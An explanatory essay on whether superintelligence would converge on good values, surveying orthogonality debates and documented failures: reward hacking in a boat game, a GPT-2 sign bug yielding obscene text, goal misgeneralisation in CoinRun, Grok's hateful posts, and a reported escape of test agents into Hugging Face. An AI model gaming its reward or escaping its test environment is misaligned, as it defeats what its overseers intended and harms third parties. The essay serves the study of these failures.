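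Part of what seems wrong with him is that his preferences change predictably. Suppose he expects a mild headache on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay a pound to exchange it for agony on Tuesday afternoon. By Tuesday morning, if he now cares about the coming afternoon, he would pay another pound to change back. He has then spent two pounds and still has the headache. An intelligent man would see this coming and want to prevent it, much as Omohundro's agents remove inconsistencies that leave them worse off. But he could do so either by starting to care about future Tuesdays or by making sure on Monday that nobody will let him cancel the exchange, and consistency alone gives him no reason to prefer one over the other.

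The philosopher Sharon Street defended such people in 2009, calling them ideally coherent eccentrics. In her view, what people have reason to do depends on what they value. If the man has no false beliefs and his values fit together, he is making no mistake, however strange he seems to us. She thinks we find this hard to accept because we imagine an ordinary person with one quirk, when someone who held such values coherently would be more like a visitor from another planet.

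Realists can agree that he would be very alien and still say he has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday, because of what agony is like. Most people probably share that intuition. Street's explanation weakens it somewhat, because our intuitions come from experience with people who care about their futures in the usual way. But the explanation doesn't show that the intuition is false.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* relies on the realist reading. It argues that a machine vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. The essay compares this machine to a fully rational man, who would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is.

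A difference between the two cases weakens the argument. Parfit's man already cares about pain on six days of the week, and on Tuesdays too once they arrive, so anyone arguing with him can ask why he makes an exception for future Tuesdays. The paperclip maximiser isn't making an exception, because it has no concern for pleasure in the first place. So even if Parfit is right that it is irrational to care about one's pain arbitrarily, it doesn't follow that it is irrational not to care about pleasure at all.

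The essayist's answer is that a machine might experience pleasure and discover from the experience that pleasure is good. One reader suggested that a paperclip maximiser able to feel pleasure might feel it only while making paperclips. The essayist replied that it would change itself to feel more. A machine devoted to its own pleasure could still be a disaster for everyone else. The essayist believes it would come to see the distinction between itself and others as arbitrary, but concedes that this is controversial, and says that a machine that cared only about its own welfare would probably be bad for humans, though perhaps good for the world as a whole.

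### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual warning about AI is logically flawed. The warning combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

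A machine that could escape our control would need general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone has supplied. If both claims are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a machine that surpassed us at everything should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the danger looks doubtful, because a program can have that skill without understanding much else. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they have no information about the world beyond the board.

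Müller and Cannon illustrate this with one of Omohundro's examples, a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It becomes dangerous when it realises that it would play better with more computing power, or that it could secure its electricity by killing everybody. To realise this, it has to look beyond chess moves to its wider situation. A person can do that too, and can go further. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

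Müller and Cannon then list thoughts that an imaginary super-Go-player, AlphaGo+++, might have. People who warn about such machines assume it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But they also seem to assume it could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can recognise what is relevant to almost anything would fail to recognise that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

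Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Thinking about the world beyond the game board helps a machine win, so it is part of the skill of reaching goals. He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, since by definition it can do whatever people can. How often it would do so is an open question and may depend on its design. But he expects it to change its goal only rarely, because it would use the old goal to judge the new one.

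He does describe one way to persuade a paperclip maximiser to adopt a different goal. A more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures it and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser rewrites its own goal to be preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because this will lead to more paperclips. It has changed its final goal after careful reflection, without concluding that ecosystems matter.

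Häggström also finds an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's question about which thoughts the Go player can have. The question could be about which thoughts the machine can consider or which it can come to believe. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Häggström thinks the same applies to the Go player and the claim that killing all humans is bad. The machine can consider the claim, but if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go" and the killing wouldn't affect the number of wins, the claim is false and the machine will reject it.

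This explains why the machine's reflections needn't stop at an arbitrary line, but only if the machine measures good and bad by its own goal. A realist will say that this is the wrong measure. Häggström considers what would happen if "bad" meant something independent of the machine's goal, such as breaking the Ten Commandments. The machine could see that killing everyone would break them and still have no reason to care, and only the Tall Order would ensure that it cared.

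The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched could never have had paperclips as its real final goal. He now admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind, and the Tall Order would rule that out.

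Müller and Cannon are right that a machine with the kind of intelligence that would make it dangerous could also reflect on its goals. But their evidence that reflection would change those goals comes from humans, who have many goals and can judge each by the others. They suggest that anyone who denies that reflection could improve a goal must be a relativist, who thinks all goals are equally good and there is nothing to discuss. Häggström, who is very sceptical about moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

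### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung agrees that a superintelligence might correctly answer any question about what someone ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers. But like Bensinger's genie, it might understand morality without caring about it.

According to internalism, judging that killing is wrong always brings a motive not to kill. This seems to rule out a machine that makes the judgement but lacks the motive. Dung replies that this objection misunderstands internalism, which is about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict that moral thoughts will cause good behaviour.

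He explains this with amoralists, people who understand morality very well and are completely unmoved by it. Some psychopaths may be real examples. An internalist can accept that a professor of ethics could be like this, but will say that the professor isn't making a real moral judgement when he calls cruelty wrong. Perhaps he only means that other people call it wrong. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, the same internalist would say that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

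His reply succeeds against internalists who are making a point about words and concepts, but it is weaker against followers of Immanuel Kant. As Müller and Cannon describe Kant's view, greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. For a Kantian, the amoral professor is failing to reason well, and a perfect reasoner wouldn't fail in that way. Dung notes that many internalists think moral judgement motivates people only if they are practically rational, and Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might not be fully rational. So a Kantian has to show that a mind can't become extremely good at planning without also becoming rational in this fuller sense, which no one in this exchange does.

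Readers of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* raised the same difficulty. One argued that even if there are moral truths and an AI has found them, it could go on doing bad things because nobody had made it care about following them. Smart psychopaths, the reader said, already seem to be in that position. The essayist answered that psychopaths do care about their own suffering. He added that very intelligent people also disagree about the nature of consciousness, but that this doesn't mean a superintelligence couldn't settle the matter. Another reader observed that the argument must assume that moral truths can motivate, as well as that they are true. The essayist agreed and said he had argued for that premise elsewhere.

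The essay also compares moral truths with mathematical ones. It argues that an AI that can take over the world must know calculus, and that if it can discover truths that aren't about physical objects, it should be able to discover moral truths too. That may be right, but Bensinger's point about feedback applies here, because a machine will soon find out if it gets its calculus wrong but may not notice mistakes in its ethics.

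The essayist gives moral realism a probability of about 85% and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. If the thesis can fail only when realism is true, these figures imply that, if realism is true, the rest of his argument has about a 59% chance of holding. He then raises the figure for realism to 92.5%, on the grounds that if realism is false there is a fair chance that nothing matters anyway. This is a mistake, because that is at most a reason to act as if realism were true, while a machine's behaviour would depend on whether it is true.

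### Whether intelligence and morality tend to come together

A weaker claim is that intelligence usually, though not necessarily, brings good values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, says that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice can no longer see education as a way to make people more moral. He argues that the professors who became Nazis were mostly second-rate, and that nearly all their best colleagues despised Hitler's ideas. He allows for exceptions such as Pascual Jordan, who helped create quantum mechanics.

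One reader of the essay explained the link between education and morality without assuming moral realism, much as Tyre explains why moral argument works between people. A child who learns that stealing makes the victim miserable may stop because the child already dislikes causing misery, but a psychopath could learn the same fact and keep stealing.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that a mind develops a single underlying ability to notice both what matters morally and what matters for understanding the world. He cites evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits. If he is right, developers might find it hard to remove an AI's sensitivity to moral considerations without damaging its intelligence. Dung again replies that a mind can be sensitive to moral considerations without being motivated by them.

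He adds that developers can train systems to maximise almost any score, even the points in a simple video game, which suggests that ability and goals are independent. He leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. He also treats the reward as fixing the system's goal, but a system trained on a good reward could still learn the wrong goal through goal misgeneralisation.

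Because of recent language models, at least one prominent researcher now believes that morality and intelligence tend to go together. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, until recently directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange about whether there is a natural concept of goodness, he says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models came to grasp what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. He once believed that a machine superhuman at everything would be superhuman at morality, but he dropped that view because game-playing systems like AlphaZero were brilliant at strategy and had no morals. He now thinks it predicted recent models much better than the view that replaced it. He still accepts that a mind can have either strategic or moral ability without the other, so he is not denying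 the orthogonality thesis.

Cognitive Revolution's July 2026 interview *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he has moved towards moral realism and lowered his estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe to 5%. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he puts the risk at 5 to 8% and calls it unacceptable. The other participant proposes discussing whether most intelligences would converge on similar values given enough time, but then suggests skipping the question for now.

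Whether a more intelligent mind would be more moral is a much harder question than whether today's models have good values. Developers train those models on human writing and reward them for decent answers, so they would probably sound moral even if there were no moral truths. Better evidence for Dalrymple's view would be a moral conclusion that a model reached contrary to its training, and that people first resisted but later accepted for good reasons.

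Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue, in an interview with Reid Blackman in *Existentialist Risk*, that nobody can align an AGI's values with ours, because the intellect that makes it general also leaves it free to think about any values it is given and reject them. Their view is close to Deutsch's account of an AGI as a person, but they don't share his confidence that the AGI would use its freedom to improve.

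### Moral truths that people would not welcome

If the Tall Order holds, and a superintelligence discovers the moral truth in time and acts on it, people would be safe only if that truth was compatible with their survival. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on what would happen if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that we should bring about as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. The superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very far from that arrangement, so the superintelligence would take them apart too.

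Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts almost everything it can reach, about a hundred billion galaxies, into pleasure but leaves the Milky Way to humans and other animals. A machine wholly committed to maximising pleasure would have no reason to make even this small exception. Häggström notes that people could choose the machine's values only if some part of the Tall Order failed.

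Others accept the unwelcome result. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* says that if it were objectively good to kill us, we shouldn't try to prevent it. Dung says that in that case we probably ought not to resist. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't wish to defend that claim. They add that extinction might not involve harming anyone, since people could, for instance, decide to have no more children.

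These positions are consistent, but they no longer offer the reassurance that made the argument attractive. A machine that wanted to replace us with hedonium would have goals as far from most people's as a sand-counter's. We could understand its reasons, and it might listen to our objections, but we might lose the debate.

Developers would probably try to prevent a model from reaching such conclusions. A podcast by the research organisation Forethought discusses the worry that developers who select against moral reasoning that looks weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. In a society that took slavery for granted, this kind of training would have removed the case against slavery from a model. It would also remove arguments for turning people into hedonium, and developers who are worse at moral philosophy than their model may be unable to tell which kind of argument they are removing.

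## Programs that did what was written and not what was meant, 2016 to 2025

Nearly all the faulty machines in the dispute so far have been imaginary. Since 2016, researchers have also described real ones. These show what goes wrong in practice, whether the resulting aim is alien or merely wrong, and how long people take to notice. Most are far too simple to count as minds in Deutsch's sense, and they can't settle whether a general intelligence would question its goals.

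### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing, so they trained the agent on its score.

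The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

This was a specification error. The program counted the points correctly, and the agent was very good at earning them. DeepMind (2020) traces the fault to the rewards for hitting targets along the way. Designers often add such rewards to make a task easier to learn, but the rewards can change which strategy is best. One safeguard is to give points for getting closer to the finish and take away the same number for moving back, so that a full circle earns nothing.

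Wanting a high score is an ordinary human goal, and plenty of people would use the lagoon if they found it. The researchers couldn't have spotted the problem from the score, because the agent was outscoring people, so somebody had to watch it play. OpenAI doesn't say how long this took.

A more skilful agent with the same reward would only have found the lagoon sooner, or found a way to score higher. Knowing what people want from a race might have helped, if the agent had also acted on that knowledge. OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players or work out a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that the second method could also fail. An agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where it was dangerous.

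Researchers now call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, and the boat is still a standard example. Laidlaw (2025) opens *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the boat and proposes that a system should pursue its measured reward while staying close to some reference behaviour, such as the way people normally do the task.

More capable AI systems still have this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged in its August 2026 report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

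### A reversed sign

In 2019, OpenAI had used a safeguard like Laidlaw's in an experiment that became better known for a bug. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wanted the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Paid workers read four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score new text as the workers would. They then trained GPT-2 to write text that scored highly.

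A model trained only to maximize a score of this kind soon stops writing normal English. In a trial with an automatic judge of cheerfulness and no safeguard, one continuation included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from the original. The first line below is their formula. They describe the bug's effect only in words, and the second line is the formula those words imply.

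Intended: R = r − β log(π/ρ)

After the bug: R = −r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, and R is the total that training tries to increase. π is the probability that the model in training would write that continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model would. If training has made a strange continuation much more likely, π/ρ is large and a penalty lowers R. β sets the size of that penalty.

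The bug crept in when the team reorganised its code, and it reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would have turned the penalty into a bonus for strange text, and the model would have produced nonsense. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty ended up working as intended while r still counted backwards. Some invented numbers show the difference:

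| Continuation | r | Penalty | Intended (r − penalty) | Whole formula reversed (−r + penalty) | Actual bug (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Obscene sentence | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

The cheerful sentence scores highest under the intended formula, nonsense does if everything is reversed, and the obscene sentence does with the actual bug. The workers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the passage it was continuing.

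The resulting aim was the reverse of a human one, so it was wrong but not alien. The model could pursue it only because the workers' choices had defined so clearly what people dislike. A mistake that scrambled the scores at random would probably have done less harm. For the same reason, a powerful machine with a reversed human goal could be worse for people than one whose goal was to make paperclips, because the paperclip maker would not be trying to upset anyone.

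A paid worker who saw the obscene text could only give it a low rating, and the bug turned low ratings into high rewards. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest adopting something like the cord that workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop production, which would have let any of the paid workers stop the training.

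Making GPT-2 more intelligent would not have helped, because a better writer trained on the same reversed score would have produced more effective obscenity. The mistake was in the scoring rule, and Omohundro's paperclip maker would also have no reason to repair a fault in its own scoring rule. A separate program that compared samples of the text with the workers' instructions could have caught the mistake in minutes, but only because it would have been designed to check what the designers meant.

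The same paper describes a specification error that was harder to fix. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told the workers to mark down inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. The workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some workers were mainly checking for copying, because that was quick.

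According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the workers' preferences "did not always match our own." A programmer can correct a reversed sign as soon as somebody finds it, but to correct the summaries, the researchers had to decide what they wanted a summary to be and then get the workers to judge by that standard.

### The coin at the end of the level

Both the code and the reward were right in the video game that illustrated goal misgeneralisation earlier. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this game, CoinRun, to test whether agents could handle levels they hadn't seen. The levels vary widely in difficulty, but the coin is always at the far right.

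In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

This behaviour fits at least two aims, moving right and reaching the wall at the end. To tell them apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and passed through every time, so it seemed to be trying to move right.

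The training method also used a second component that estimated future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and seeing the coin made no clear difference to them. So two parts of one system had learned different aims, and neither valued the coin. Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges every change by its current goals, but in a system like this it isn't obvious which part's goals count as the agent's.

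Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier defended the orthogonality thesis, tested a trained agent with Maranhão and other colleagues in *CoinRun* (2023). They ran it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50%, so the trained agent was probably collecting most of its coins by accident. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

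This fault is easy to fix once developers know about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But developers have to know what to vary, and Shah and colleagues point out that training data always leave many things fixed, such as the absence of a major world war, and that nobody can list them all in advance.

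Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their agent used unrewarded observations from some of the new levels to form two theories of its goal. It could then show a person a picture matching each theory, and the person would pick the right one. The agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels with this single answer, and in 65.42% when it pursued both goals without one. The paper's subtitle calls this a solution to goal misgeneralisation, which is too strong, since the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method is also proprietary, and the researchers were testing their own invention. Still, an agent that can detect that its training fits two goals has a reason to check with a person, and Loosemore's nanny would need such a reason too.

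#### Keys that open nothing

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on final goals. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

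Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent acted as if it wanted them for their own sake. In effect, an instrumental goal had become a final one. People do something similar when they keep saving money they will never spend. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. If trained systems often acquire goals this way, their goals will tend to be things that were useful during training, a much narrower range than Bostrom's space of possible goals. Such goals could still be disastrous if a system pursued them far enough.

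#### Whether learning removes the fault

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample conversations about sums such as x + y − 3. Each sum had exactly two unknown values, and the model in the samples asked for both before answering. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. The samples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first", although the written instructions said to answer once all the values were known. A more capable language model would probably have avoided the mistake, because it could have worked out the intended rule from what it had already read.

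That wouldn't necessarily help the CoinRun agent. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues, better planning can make a system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent needed evidence about what its designers wanted and a reason to act on it. The sphere-visiting agent described earlier got some evidence from its penalties but didn't act on it.

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent did eventually correct itself. It earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing, and it never stopped learning. As it became good at chopping, it destroyed nearly all the trees in most of its simulated worlds. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees standing for the forest to regrow. In versions where a forest could not regrow once the last tree was gone, the agent still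 cut down every tree.

This gives some support to the critical rationalists' hope that a system can overcome a bad start by learning. But the agent improved because its rewards still measured what the designers wanted and because it survived its mistake. A system would lack one or both of these advantages if it stopped learning from its designers' rewards or did something irreversible first.

None of these experiments shows how common the fault is. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The fault can also be hard to identify in a system that people use. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave a user detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to give informative answers to every question because few of its training questions were harmful. But during training, OpenAI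 had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have rewarded such advice.

### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which it said had accidentally restored some old instructions that the company had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

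Grok's instructions were written in ordinary English. xAI tested removing different parts of them and identified three lines as the cause of Grok's hateful posts. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When earlier posts in a conversation were hateful, Grok matched them.

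xAI said that a coding error brought back the instructions. But the instruction to reflect a post's tone was also a specification error, since whoever wrote it presumably didn't want Grok to reflect the tone of a Nazi. Nobody had to define friendliness in code, as older writers had expected someone would, but the instruction still left out something its writer cared about.

xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours, which would be until about 3 p.m. that day. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that by that evening the company was deleting posts, and that it credited X's users with helping it to find problems quickly. A public system has many more people watching it than GPT-2 had overnight, but they notice a fault only by being exposed to it. xAI later removed the old code,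 restructured the system and published its new instructions.

The update may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, before the update. The new version included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of the update, but the effect of an instruction depends on the model that receives it. A model with different training might have matched a user's informal style and still refused to praise Hitler. xAI's tests could show which lines set off the behaviour in Grok, but not how another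 model would have responded.

Like the obscene version of GPT-2, Grok was imitating people at their worst, which can be understood without a theory of alien minds. It's less clear whether more intelligence would have prevented the posts. A more capable model might have inferred that xAI wouldn't want them, but it would also have been better at matching a user's tone. To avoid the posts, it would have had to give xAI's wishes, or its own moral standards, more weight than the instruction. xAI says the instructions led Grok to "ignore its core values" in some circumstances, which assumes that training had given Grok such values.

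## Whether trained models hold human moral ideas, 2023 to 2026

A language model learns from human writing, much of it about who treated whom badly, before anyone trains it to do a job. Early writing about AI goals described programmers who would have to define kindness in code, so it gives little reason to expect Grok, or any other chatbot, to have values like ours. Deutsch expects AGIs to begin their lives in our culture, and language models do so almost literally, though he doesn't count them as minds.

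### Knowing a value and holding it

A model can't predict human writing well without some grasp of human motives. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives an example from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained. The model completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what each character wanted and what Linda didn't know.

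Pretraining rewards plausible text, and a rival might plausibly act as David did, so his betrayal doesn't show that the model approves of betrayal. An agent represents a value if it can use a concept of that value to describe and predict things. It holds the value if the value guides its choices even when ignoring it would serve the agent's other goals and nobody would notice. A con man represents trust very well, since his living depends on knowing what creates it, but he doesn't hold it as a value.

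Even if a model's moral verdicts matched those of the public or of professional ethicists on every dilemma, that would show only that it can predict what people say. To find out whether it holds the values behind those verdicts, researchers need to see what it does when acting on them means giving something up, or change a concept inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Whether different models form the same concepts

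If an artificial mind's concepts had nothing in common with ours, it couldn't hold our values, because it couldn't understand them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the concepts of different models are becoming more alike. A model turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, its representation of that item. Because each model has its own code, Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together, rather than comparing the numbers directly. If three of the five photographs nearest to a wedding photograph are the same in both models, that photograph scores 0.6.

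Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks agreed with each other more about which images were similar than the weak ones did. They also tested language models on captions from Wikipedia and vision models on the matching images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it treated as similar matched the images the vision models treated as similar. Huh and colleagues think this happens because pictures and captions both record the same world, and because there are fewer ways to be good at many tasks than at a few. They named this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis after Plato, who compared ordinary experience to shadows on the wall of a cave.

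If they are right, people have a better chance of understanding an artificial mind, as Deutsch expects, but the implications for its goals are less clear. A shared world pushes models towards the same facts. It would push them towards the same moral conclusions only if moral realism is true and the evidence they learn from reveals the moral truths. Models trained on human text might still converge on an accurate representation of what people call cruel, but that representation could be used to harm people as easily as to care for them.

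Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. One cause is width, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each item. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once, two unrelated representations get a chance score roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the chance score. The chance score for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, or about 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,000 items.

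The other cause is depth. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 30-layer models give 900 pairs and two 60-layer models give 3,600, so a high score by chance is more likely with deeper models.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, for example, and recalculating the scores each time. They counted a real score as zero unless it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. The convergence in whole arrangements largely disappeared, but the neighbour overlap remained. Different models still tended to place the same items near each other, but the distances between items differed.

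This isn't settled either. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for picking the best pair of layers could have removed the wider convergence, so models may still be converging overall. They also point out that neighbour overlap, the original evidence, is a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

Models with similar representations may still use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether its answer would be right. They split each model's layers at the point where the probe first beat chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the models' representations was 0.875 before that point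 and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

They also found that untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity behind the high figure probably comes from the models' common design. The low figure may exaggerate how differently the models reason, because later layers prepare each model's next piece of text and the models divide text into different pieces.

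One experiment comes closer to testing whether models hold the information they represent. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result, so the models shared some information about correctness. Removing this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers, depending on the test. A model can evidently contain information that barely affects its answers, but the probe hadn't found much for the models to use.

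It is also philosophically difficult to say what an internal pattern represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding similar structures in different models isn't enough, and recommends looking at what a system does with them. Suppose a pattern becomes active whenever a model reads about cruelty. It might represent cruelty or the disapproving words people use to describe it. Ordinary text rarely separates the two, but a cheerful account of a cruel act would.

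### Concepts that change what a model does

Researchers can test what a pattern does by strengthening it and observing how the model behaves. They often find patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into features. Each feature is active for only a small share of inputs and often corresponds to something a person can recognise. Marks and colleagues describe work by Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were strongly active when the model processed text about people who behaved in those ways. When the researchers added one of them to the model's activity, the assistant started to behave that way too.

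Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns for traits such as "evil", and could break the "evil" pattern down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern for being an assistant. It placed the assistant near helpful, professional kinds of people, and it was present after pretraining, before developers had trained the model to be an assistant.

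These experiments are better evidence than a model's answers to moral questions because they show that its moral concepts are connected to its behaviour. For example, the concept a model uses to recognise sarcasm in a novel can make it sarcastic. But the concepts include bad ones, and a model that can represent manipulation well enough to recognise it also has what it needs to manipulate people. The experiments don't show which traits will be active when nobody is adjusting them.

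Researchers may also be finding human-like patterns because those are the easiest to recognise. Marks and colleagues compare this to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there. If training also creates patterns that match no human idea, current methods may miss many of them.

### Preferences between lives and between tasks

Another approach is to infer a model's values from its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues made language models choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred preferences that would explain their choices. The general method is to score the outcomes so that the model usually picks the one with the higher score. If a model nearly always picks A over B and B over C, but also C over A, no set of scores will fit. If the scores fit, they imply exchange rates between outcomes. For example, if saving ten people from one country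 gets the same score as saving one person from another, the model is treating the second person's life as worth ten of the others.

Mazeika and colleagues found troubling trade-offs in which some people's lives counted for more than others'. If the trade-offs are real, they matter a great deal, because a model might represent the idea that all lives are equal, and express it in its answers, but make choices on some other basis.

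The weakness of the method is that a forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. A model with no view about which of two groups to save might pick whichever option comes first, and swapping the order would reveal that bias. A slight leaning that comes from how often a country's name appears near sad news is harder to detect, and the scores could make it look like a considered judgement about the value of a life. It would help to let the model answer that it has no preference, and to check whether the same trade-offs appear when it allocates medicine or money in a realistic task.

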